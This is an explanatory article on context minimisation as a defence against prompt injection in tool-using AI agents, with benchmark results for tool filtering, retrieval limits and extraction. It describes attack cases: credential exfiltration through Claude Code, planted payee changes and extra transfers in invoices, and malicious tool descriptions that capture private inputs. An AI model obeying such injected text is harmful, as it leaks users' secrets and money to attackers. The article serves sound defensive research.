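# Context minimisation as a defence against prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

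## How outside material reaches an AI agent and how injected instructions work

Context minimisation is a defence for AI agents that limits what the agent's language model can read. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools (such as a web search, an email account or a command line) and reading what they return until it has finished the task. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and a web page, an incoming email or a file in a public code repository may contain text that an attacker put there to make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. This attack is called prompt injection. Training has made models more resistant to it, but not immune. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

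Context minimisation assumes that this weakness will remain, and restricts which material enters the model's context (all the text the model can see when it chooses its next step), in what form, and for how long. Developers often add a second barrier, a sandbox, which is a closed environment that limits the files, network addresses and programs an agent can reach. Because these defences limit what the agent can see and do, it will sometimes fail at things its user wanted.

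### The agent loop

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can read and write a user's calendar and email. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request. The model generates a tool call to read today's calendar. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the day's entries to the context. The model chooses its next step from this updated context, and writes an email to John Doe containing the schedule. Once the email is sent, the model stops and reports back to the user.

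Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, write the usual bookkeeping as a rule:

c_k = c_(k−1) ⊕ τ_k

Here c_k is the context after step k, τ_k is the new step (the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result), and ⊕ means "append to the end". Under this rule, nothing is removed from the context. The model can look back at any earlier result when a plan fails, which gives agents much of their flexibility. But a sentence from the first tool result is still in the context when the model chooses its tenth step, even if the task no longer needs it.

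The other weakness is that instructions and data, including the developer's rules, the user's request and the calendar entries, reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to obey some and only read others, but the model has to interpret the labels as part of its input. Suppose an outsider sends the user a meeting invitation whose description contains an order to AI assistants instead of an agenda. The model has to recognise that nobody with authority over it wrote the order, and that it should pass the text on or leave it out rather than obey it. It usually does, but nothing in the loop guarantees that it will.

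### What can carry an injection

Text counts as untrusted content if someone other than the user or the system's developer could have written or altered it. By this definition, almost everything a busy agent reads is untrusted. An agent's attack surface is everywhere an attacker can put text that the agent may read or act on.

Web pages and emails are the obvious carriers of injected instructions, since anyone can publish a page or send an email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden text that requests a month of internal messages. A user who asks for a summary of the inbox unknowingly triggers the attack. A reputable site can also carry injected instructions if it lets visitors post text, as in Wen and colleagues' example of product reviews in an online shop. Documents that an agent retrieves from a shared folder carry the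 same risk, and so do their file names, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include among the things an attacker may control when an assistant sorts a user's files.

Most outside material reaches an agent through tool results, which can contain malicious instructions even when the tool itself is trustworthy. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account Anthropic published in May 2026, gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub. The connector can pass its malware checks and still load a README file (a software project's introductory page) in which an attacker has planted instructions. Repository files matter most to coding agents, which read them in bulk and sometimes run what they find. Tool descriptions attract less suspicion, but they are in the context before the agent calls any tool. If a tool runs on someone else's server, its owner can change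 it after the user has approved it.

Many agents keep notes, preferences or project instructions in files and load them at the start of each session. If an injection gets into one of those files, the agent loads it again every session, long after the page or email that brought it has gone. Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents carry over more and more context between sessions.

The company's staff discovered by accident that Slack, the workplace chat service, was part of their attack surface. After an internal security exercise, they posted a working attack prompt there for colleagues to discuss. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string of characters to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

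### Direct and indirect injection

The attacker's text arrives through the user's own input in a direct injection, and through outside material that the agent fetches in an indirect one. Some writers reserve "direct" for cases where the user is the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. But a user can also pass on an attacker's text unknowingly. In the exercise behind the Slack episode, in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee by email into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and the user had typed this instruction. Filtering web pages and emails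 would not have helped either.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite 2022 work on the general attack by Riley Goodside, Simon Willison, and Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models don't separate instructions from other text as firmly, so the same defence isn't available against prompt injection.

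An injection can do damage in two ways, which Wen and colleagues call control-flow and data-flow manipulation. In control-flow manipulation, the injected text makes the agent call a tool the task doesn't need. In the schedule example, text in a calendar entry could make the agent search through old emails. In data-flow manipulation, the agent makes exactly the calls it should, but the attacker's text changes their inputs, so that John Doe receives a false schedule or the email goes to someone else. A fixed list of permitted actions stops the extra search but doesn't prevent the false schedule.

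Wen and colleagues also define injection formally. They compare the agent's run on clean material with its run on the contaminated version, and count an injection whenever the actions or observations differ. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it also counts cases where the model notices the hidden instruction, stops and warns the user. In practice, researchers use the narrower test of whether the attacker got what they wanted.

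### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Researchers need both measures because an agent that refuses to open any email is safe from attacks sent by email but can't do tasks that require reading it. They often add utility under attack, the share of tasks the agent completes when the material it reads contains an injection. With this third measure, they can also detect cases where the agent ignores the attacker's instruction but gets confused or gives up before completing the user's task, such as sending the schedule to the boss.

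Attack success rates are hard to compare because testers calculate them differently. One tester reports the share of all attempts that succeed, another the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and a third the chance of at least one success in ten or a hundred attempts. Attacks on the same model can have a success rate under 1% by one measure and above 50% by another.

Much of the research on defences uses AgentDojo, a test suite that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent 97 user tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel applications. Another 629 injection cases each combine a user task with an attacker's goal and place the attacker's text where the agent will come across it. A program then checks the state of the applications, such as whether money has moved or an email has been sent, so the test does not need another model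 to judge the results. Agent Security Bench (ASB) is broader, with more than 400 tools across ten scenarios, from finance to autonomous driving. It includes attacks on the user's prompt and the agent's memory as well as on tool results.

An agent's basic competence limits these scores. In Wen and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the undefended agent completed 63.54% of the ordinary tasks without any attack. A defence that lowers utility to 60% has therefore reduced it by about 3.5 percentage points, not 40. A less competent agent may also look safer than it is, because it may fail at the attacker's task too.

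AgentDojo's standard attacks are also fixed in advance. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. Anthropic warns that a model may do well against familiar attack patterns but remain vulnerable to new ones.

### How well current models resist unaided

Models became much harder to inject between late 2025 and late 2026. In a November 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that competing models did worse. By May 2026, Anthropic put the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% on single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

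Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. Gray Swan tested it on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks, chosen from public competitions because they worked against many models. Without injection-specific safeguards, an attacker's chance of success was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. After fifteen attempts, the figure was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

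I would not line these figures up too neatly.

 

The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while the Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, the reported set gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed how it ran the model. The type of work matters at least as much as these changes. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

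The spread is just as wide for Fable 5.1 once the attacker gets to prepare. Gray Swan has built an automated attacker, Shade, that learns from its failures, and it trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are Anthropic's results without its injection detectors:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
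| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, attacks first developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

The 56.87% figure needs a large qualification because Fable 5.1 did not answer every request. It runs with classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity content and redirect suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests were redirected, and every successful attack came from the older model's responses. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifiers may have diverted the attacks that would have worked on Fable 5.1, so this result does not show that the model alone is nearly immune. Opus 4.8 is also not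 the only vulnerable model. The same attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, and some of those successes were against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test.

### Why a small rate still matters

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1%, this is about 9.5% after a hundred attempts and 63% after a thousand. Measured rates climb more slowly. Opus 4.5's 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would imply 99% after a hundred, but The Decoder reports 63%. This is probably because attempts resemble one another, so they succeed early in some scenarios and always fail in others.

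This gives the defender only limited help, because an attacker can try many targets instead of retrying one. An email that works one time in a thousand, sent to a thousand inboxes that agents summarise, succeeds once on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. An attacker can also practise on other models. Gray Swan trained its earlier coding attacker against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged against newer ones. Anthropic replies that real attackers seldom know the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be detected. The point about detection is fair for a company that watches its own logs, but weaker when a thousand unconnected users each receive one email.

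### Three aims of minimisation

Some injections will work on any model that reads enough of them, so a designer can try to have the agent read fewer. For example, an assistant that fetches only today's calendar entries won't read an invitation that an attacker has planted in next month's. Reducing exposure in this way means selecting which documents, tools and messages enter the context.

A different aim is to limit an injection's influence once the agent has read it. The system might delete a tool result after use, pass on only the time and title of each meeting, or settle the list of actions before it opens the calendar. The attacker's text still enters the system, but it can affect fewer of the agent's choices or has less space for instructions.

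The remaining aim is to keep secrets out of the agent's reach, so that a successful injection can expose little of value. An assistant that has not loaded the mailbox, and has no tool for opening it, cannot forward old messages. Anthropic likewise argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user's carelessness, a model's improvisation or an attack. In the case of the employee who pasted in the researcher's prompt, reading fewer web pages would not have helped, but an agent without access to the credentials file could not have sent its contents.

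## Why showing an agent less untrusted text reduces an attacker's influence

An assistant that opens forty emails is more likely to read one containing an injection than an assistant that opens five. This is the simplest reason to show an agent less untrusted text, but it only makes exposure to an attack less likely. The argument is stronger when the model that chooses the actions never reads outside text, or receives it only as a choice from a short list.

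### Fewer items, fewer injections

Suppose an agent reads n items, and each carries an injection with probability p, independently of the others. All n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of reading at least one injection has the same form as the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one email in 200 carries an injection, an agent that reads 40 emails has about an 18% chance of reading at least one injection, while an agent that reads five has about a 2.5% chance. At rates this low, the chance is close to the number of emails multiplied by the injection rate, so an agent that reads half as many emails is roughly half as likely to encounter an injection.

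A model may not obey every injection it reads. If it obeys one in a hundred, both figures fall about a hundredfold, and the agent that reads less is still seven or eight times less likely to obey one.

Exposure also depends on how long an item stays in the context, since the agent rereads it before every later step. Wen and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo with an undefended agent. In tasks that took four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injection arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. They attribute the difference to repeated reading, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because a late injection also leaves the agent fewer steps to carry it out.

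The formula doesn't hold when the attacker can influence which items the agent reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that screens résumés. Search software compares each résumé with the job requirements and passes only the few closest matches to a model, which summarises the candidates' strengths. But the job advertisement is public, so an attacker can write a résumé that matches it closely. If one of 200 résumés is malicious, five chosen at random would include it 2.5% of the time, while five chosen by similarity could include it nearly every time. An agent is likewise more likely to read a malicious web page if it is written to rank highly for a common search.

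Selection works better when it relies on something the attacker can't easily fake, such as a verified sender. Even then, the agent has to see some untrusted text. If the user asks it to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, it has to read that email, and if an attacker wrote the email, n is 1 and p is 100%.

### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

In some designs, one model, called the planner, chooses the actions and calls the tools, while a separate component handles untrusted text. If nothing the planner receives depends on that text, an attacker can't influence the planner's choice of actions by changing the text.

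Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described it in 1982, and SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, credits it with underpinning security policies for military computers. There the aim was to stop secret data from affecting what people without clearance could see. Protection against tampering needs the same condition with the roles changed, so that untrusted input doesn't affect trusted output. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, write it for a program f that takes one tainted and one untainted input and produces one output of each kind. The program is noninterfering if, for all a and a′,

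f(a, b) = (c, d) ⇒ f(a′, b) = (c′, d)

Here a and a′ are any two versions of the tainted input, and b is the untainted input. Replacing a with a′ may change the tainted output from c to c′, but the untainted output d stays the same. For the assistant that emails today's schedule to John Doe, b is the user's request, a is the content of the calendar, c is the text of the email, and d is the list of tool calls. The assistant reads today's entries and writes one email to John Doe, whatever the calendar contains.

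Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an injection. If a planner never reads the attacker's text, how susceptible it is to injection doesn't affect its safety.

The condition is easy to break by accident, though. Li and colleagues describe a program that tests a tainted value and, if it is true, sets an untainted variable to true. The program never copies the tainted value, yet the variable may end up with the same content. Something similar happens in an agent when the planner is told that a step failed, returned an empty list or needed three attempts. An attacker may be able to cause any of these outcomes by changing an email, so they carry information to the planner even though it receives none of the email's text.

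Attackers can also influence the planner through tool descriptions, because the planner has to read them. According to *SPA* (2026), a malicious description can bias the planner towards a compromised tool. The designer can also be wrong about which sources to trust. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. A user's request is also not fully trusted if the user has pasted an attacker's prompt into it.

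The larger problem is that many tasks require the agent to react to what it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the user's files and messages contained. An example is "Read the top three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack", because the planner can pass the emails along without reading them. A planner that is fully independent of the data can do only tasks of this kind. It can't do "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because it would have to know what the tasks are.

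Noninterference would forbid even more if it also covered secrets. Dongol considers an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. Noninterference rules this out because the replies depend on private data, even though the user asked for the service. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference version that follows the same plan and never obeys outside text, and has machine-checked proofs for particular designs. Costa and colleagues also judge full noninterference too restrictive, because in practice an agent that had read something secret could no longer use any tool that might write somewhere public. They use a weaker guarantee that blocks direct flows of secret data, although an observer might still infer something from the order of the tool calls.

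### Counting what a narrow answer can carry

A designer who can't cut the planner off from outside text can still restrict what gets through. Suppose the planner learns about an email only as one of m possible values, such as "yes" or "no", and everything else it receives comes from trusted sources. The attacker has an unlimited number of emails to choose from, but the planner can receive only m different inputs, so it can respond in at most m ways. (Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Strictly speaking, the attacker chooses among m sets of odds, and chance does the rest.)

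A channel that can carry any one of m values has a width of log2(m) bits. One bit allows two values, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible values.

| What the planner receives | Possible values (m) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| A 30-character method name, 63 symbols allowed | 63^30, about 10^54 | about 179 bits |
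| 40 characters of free text, 95 symbols allowed | 95^40, about 10^79 | about 263 bits |

The 63 symbols are the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits and the underscore. Each carries log2(63), or about 5.98 bits, so a string of thirty carries about 179 bits. Free text can use all 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, which carry about 6.57 bits each.

The method name comes from a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose for coding agents. A model without tools reads the untrusted documentation and passes on only a formal description of the functions in it, with each name limited to, for example, 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this if the formatting rules are strict enough. The rules make an attack harder, but a 30-character name can hold as much information as 27 characters of free text, which is enough for several words joined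 by underscores. A description of twenty functions contains twenty such names, so an attacker could still get a lot of text through a strict format.

These widths are upper limits on an attacker's influence, because most 30-character strings are gibberish and a model may ignore an instruction even when it can read one. In practice, the calculation is mainly useful for judging whether a designer can check every possibility. A designer can work out what the planner would do with each of eight categories, but not with each of 10^54 names.

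The system built by Costa and colleagues ranks data types by how much information they can hold, from true/false values through fixed lists of options to free text. A security policy can then let the planner act on a true/false value taken from an untrusted email but not on a sentence from the same email.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar rules by a different argument. It allows whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a fixed list, on the grounds that an instruction needs free text and none of these can hold any. The two arguments differ on large numbers. A whole number without an upper limit can carry any amount of information, and a long list of small numbers could spell out a sentence in a simple letter code. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this.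 A planner probably wouldn't translate numbers into words without being told to, so their argument has some force, but it doesn't quantify the attacker's influence. To do that, the designer also has to limit the range of each number.

The channel also widens with each follow-up question from the planner. Ten yes/no answers about an attacker's document can carry up to 10 bits, or 1,024 combinations. But if the ten answers are about ten separate emails and the attacker wrote only one, the attacker controls just 1 bit, provided a separate copy of the model processes each email.

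### Choosing the action and filling it in

A planner that fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text protects the control flow (which tools the agent calls, and in what order), which is the output d in the noninterference formula. The attacker can still influence the data flow, meaning the values passed to those calls, through the other output, c. This may be enough for the attack to succeed.

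*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) uses four versions of an invoice to distinguish attacks that alter an agent's control flow from those that alter only its data. A user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent follows any instructions in the invoice. The first version is ordinary. The second contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, the third to pay Mallory an additional £1,000, and the fourth to delete Bob's email afterwards. The extra payment and the deletion alter the control flow because they add actions that the task didn't include. The changed payee alters only the data because the agent still makes a single payment.

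Under Dongol's test, an agent's behaviour passes if a reference agent that never obeys outside text could have behaved the same way, given some invoice. Paying twice and deleting the email both fail, because the reference agent could never have done either. Changing the payee to Mallory passes, because an attacker who writes the invoice could have entered Mallory as the payee. The test sensibly isolates what the injection adds, but the user has paid Mallory in either case and needs a separate check on the payee.

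Fixing an agent's actions in advance protects less when its tools are general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and has committed to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Injected text can't add a third command, but it could still make the assistant search for sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. With a tool that runs any command, there is almost no difference between choosing the action and supplying the tool's input, because the input is the command to run.

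A designer can also protect some of the values. For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring that the decision to send and the recipient both come from trusted material, while the message itself may draw on a web search. An attacker who controls the search result can then put false statements in the message but can't change who receives it.

### A short answer can still be false

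Restricting what can pass from untrusted text to the planner limits what an attacker can make the planner do, but it doesn't make the information that gets through more accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate copy of a model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can't make the agent send other documents to the attacker, but they can make the model answer "yes", so that the file is sent to the accountants. They note that the attacker could have achieved as much by submitting a real invoice. That is true in this example, but a false "yes" to "has the manager approved this payment?" could cost much more, even though the answer is equally restricted.

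*Quantification of Integrity*, by Clarkson and Schneider, distinguishes contamination from suppression. Contamination is the amount of information from untrusted input that reaches a trusted output, and suppression is the amount of information about the correct output that is lost. The paper shows that a program can have either without the other. A program that returns the correct value with the attacker's text attached has contamination but no suppression, while one that scrambles the value with random noise has suppression but no contamination. An attacker who controls a yes/no answer can contribute only 1 bit of contamination, but the correct answer is also only 1 bit long, so all of it may be lost.

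Noninterference doesn't guarantee correct answers either. A program that returns the same wrong result whatever the attacker writes still satisfies noninterference, which is one reason Li and colleagues consider it weaker than the integrity people need in practice. *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, by Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, likewise distinguishes between independence from untrusted input and the preservation of an invariant, a condition that must stay true of the data. For example, a payment agent could have the invariant that no payment may exceed the amount on the purchase order. This would catch an invoice for ten times the agreed price, but not one for the right amount with the wrong bank account.

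Jacob and colleagues do not try to prevent attacks that use misleading values, and they acknowledge that an attacker could still misdirect the planner this way. Their shopping agent has some protection because it reduces product reviews to scores from 0 to 10 and takes the median. One dishonest review among forty hardly moves the median, but an attacker who can post thirty of the forty can set it to any score.

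## Choosing which documents and tools the agent sees

A designer can reduce what an agent reads and can do by switching off tools, dropping passages from search results, and cutting each tool result down to the part the task needs. These defences are easy to add because the agent loop stays the same. But they all depend on choosing correctly what to keep, and an attacker who knows how that choice is made can write text designed to be kept.

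### Switching off tools the task doesn't need

AgentDojo includes a defence called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any data, a language model receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and selects the tools the task needs. Software then disables the rest. For the request to send today's schedule to John Doe, the model should select the tool that reads the calendar and the tool that sends email. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the agent may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting files. The entry can't change which tools are available, because the model selected them before the agent opened the calendar.

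In a February 2026 comparison, Wen and colleagues found that the tool filter lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.66% to 8.34%, while benign utility fell only from 63.54% to 61.53%. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) report tests of the filter on other models, including several from 2025. The table compares results for one standard AgentDojo attack, which presents the attacker's instruction as an important message.

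| Model | Tested by | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, tool filter | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Wen and colleagues | 30.66% | 8.34% | 63.54% | 61.53% |
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 33.23% | 5.41% | 78.35% | 72.16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yu and colleagues | 22.23% | 5.58% | 49.48% | 44.33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yu and colleagues | 26.45% | 5.69% | 61.86% | 64.95% |
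| Qwen3-32B | Yu and colleagues | 29.82% | 7.90% | 83.51% | 72.16% |
| Qwen3-Max | Zhang and colleagues | 33.38% | 0.00% | 85.57% | 6.19% |

On the first five models, the filter stopped roughly three quarters or more of the attacks that would have succeeded. It failed on Qwen3-Max despite a perfect security score, because the agent completed only six of 97 ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues blame the rigid list of permitted tools, which blocked legitimate work that needed several steps. But the filter reduced task completion by at most 11 percentage points for the other models on the same benchmark, so Qwen3-Max probably produced unusually bad lists. A developer who changes the underlying model would need to retest the filter.

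How well the filter works also depends on the type of attack. On GPT-3.5-turbo, an attack disguised as tool documentation succeeded 73.57% of the time without a defence and 15.71% of the time with the filter.

The filter can't stop an attack that needs only the task's own tools. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. In a note added to the bill, an attacker requests a second transfer of the same amount to a different account, as a service charge. The agent can't pay the bill without the money-transfer tool, so the filter leaves that tool on and the second transfer goes through. A tool that could pay only the user's registered suppliers would have stopped it, but the filter chooses among existing tools and doesn't narrow them.

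Some requests also don't reveal which tools the task will need. If the user writes "do what Alice asked in her email", the model has to guess which tools are needed before the email has been opened. When Weng and colleagues tested the filter on requests that left out important details, benign utility fell from 92.5% to 65.0%.

### When an attacker writes the tool description

A malicious tool description can mislead the model that picks the tools, just as it can bias a planner. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who publishes a malicious tool on a public platform, where unsuspecting users install it. The attacker controls the tool's name, description and code but can't see the user's conversations, and the tool receives only the inputs the agent passes to it. The attack therefore works only if the agent chooses the tool and includes private material in those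 inputs, which the tool's code can then send to the attacker.

Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write names and descriptions that achieved both aims, and tested the results on 200 simulated users. An agent running on the small open model Qwen3-8B chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the attack targeted the user's request, and for 89% when it targeted the conversation history. Once chosen, the tool received the request almost word for word. The attack also transferred to models not used in training. GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool for 71% of users when the attack targeted the request. In a separate test, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases.

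Screening the descriptions hardly helped. Four detectors, including a scanner built for tools of this kind, each missed 97% to 100% of 200 malicious tools. The descriptions contained no explicit instructions for a detector to find, only plausible claims about what each tool needed to work properly.

A tool filter would have to choose from the same descriptions, so it could easily keep the malicious tool. It might even make the attack more likely to succeed by removing legitimate tools that compete with the malicious one. Jia and colleagues found that attacks targeting the user's list of installed tools grew weaker as the number of legitimate tools increased, partly because of this competition. It would be safer for a person to approve each tool before any model reads its description, and again whenever the owner changes the tool.

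### Retrieving fewer passages

Many agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents and adding the passages they find to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search software usually converts the question and each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then compares the question's embedding with each passage's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The simplest way to limit what the agent reads is to keep only the few passages most similar to the question.

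In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested this limit on 694 questions, each with a short text that contained the answer and an injection in one of five styles. They split each text into spans of one or more sentences and kept the five spans most similar to the question. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-70B followed the injection in 70.49% of cases and answered 39.43% of the questions correctly. With only the five spans, it followed the injection in 7.64% of cases and answered 84.29% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose because the model less often carried out the attacker's task instead of answering.

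MINE, the method they propose, also ranks spans by relevance but adds a penalty for spans that don't resemble the rest of the selection. It looks for the selection with the highest score:

score = −½ log(1 − s²) − αV

In this formula, s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the selected spans, V measures how widely the spans are scattered around that average, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The first term estimates mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Under Phan and colleagues' approximation, it depends only on s. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.14 when s is 0.5 and about 0.83 when s is 0.9. The scatter penalty is meant to catch unrelated text, such as an order to write a shoe advertisement among several sentences about an architect.

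A text with n spans has 2^n possible selections, too many to try them all. MINE starts with equal weights for every span and adjusts them together in 20 small steps, each in the direction that raises the score. The weights can't become negative and always add up to 1. MINE keeps the five spans with the highest weights, or 40 for a long text, and puts the most relevant first. The model then receives the question and these spans, with an instruction to answer from them alone.

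On the small model Llama-3.2-3B, attacks succeeded 11.96% of the time without the penalty and 0.46% with α set to 0.4. On Llama-3.1-70B, MINE reduced attack success to 0.55% and raised accuracy to 91.93%, better than plain ranking on both measures. When there was no attack, MINE lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.51% to 92.22%. Phan and colleagues then had a language model expand the texts to an average of 4,032 words, and average attack success stayed below 2% on all three models they tested.

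MINE reduces task performance only slightly, partly because the researchers kept only questions that a single span could answer. A user who wants every deadline in a contract, or a summary of the whole document, may need spans that MINE discards. The method also relies on ordinary sentences, so it may split tables badly, and filters for source code need a different unit of text.

Phan and colleagues also tested MINE on 510 cases in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a harmful tool. MINE reduced the share of Llama-3.1-70B's well-formed responses that used the attacker's tool from 96.50% to 2.06%. The test measured only the agent's next action, so it can't show whether MINE also removed data that the agent needed to finish the user's task.

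### Keeping only the needed data from a tool result

A tool often returns more data than the agent needs. An agent that needs one person's email address may call a contacts tool and also receive their phone number, postal address and a comments field, where an attacker can put an injection. Yu and colleagues use a language model to extract the useful part. When the agent decides to call a tool, the model first specifies the expected data, its format and any logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, the model receives the tool result together with these expectations and extracts the smallest set of data that the agent needs for its next step, and the agent sees only this extract.

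Extraction doesn't help much when the agent needs a long piece of text, such as an email to summarise. For these cases, Yu and colleagues add a trigger check. They show the text to a model and see whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the system either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that prompted the call. Otherwise, the text goes to the agent.

They tested both steps on AgentDojo with three standard attacks and three models. Their published averages count the attack-free run as a fourth condition with 0% attack success, which makes every defence look more effective than it was. The attack success rates below are Qwen3-32B's averages over the three attacks alone.

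| Defence on Qwen3-32B | Benign utility | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.51% | 13.8% |
| Tool filter | 72.16% | 3.4% |
| Extraction from the tool result alone | 63.92% | 1.0% |
| Extraction with the full conversation | 72.16% | 0.9% |
| Extraction from the tool result alone, then trigger check | 45.36% | 0.1% |

Extraction with the full conversation was the best of these options, completing as many ordinary tasks as the tool filter with about a quarter of the attack success rate. The extra context helped Qwen3-32B identify the relevant data but made this harder for Llama-3.1-70B, whose benign utility fell from 49.48% without a defence to 25.77%.

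The trigger check is unsuitable for most uses because it lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point and left the agent unable to complete more than half of its ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook normal data for a trigger and removed information needed for the task. The check is also poorly suited to to-do lists and emails from a manager, which a user may want the agent to act on.

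Extraction also misses false data in the right format. Yu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a payment to "Doctor John". The contact details list the attacker's email address as the doctor's, and the extraction step passes it to the agent.

### When the injection is relevant to the task

Relevance filters work best when the injected text has little to do with the task. Weng and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentLure, to test defences when the injection is in the material the agent needs to make a decision. Its 40 tasks cover banking, travel, office and chat applications, and each request leaves something for the agent to find out. Each task is paired with eight kinds of attack, making 320 cases. The attacks place the injection in a document, a tool result, a tool description, a stored memory, an installed set of instructions or a message from another agent.

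Such attacks are difficult to filter. In the electricity bill example, the note about a service charge is closely related to paying a bill, so MINE might well keep it. A model told to extract the amounts and accounts for payment could include the second transfer for the same reason. Marking outside text as data didn't help on AgentLure either. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 28.8% of the time, which rose to 34.7% when special markers surrounded the outside text.

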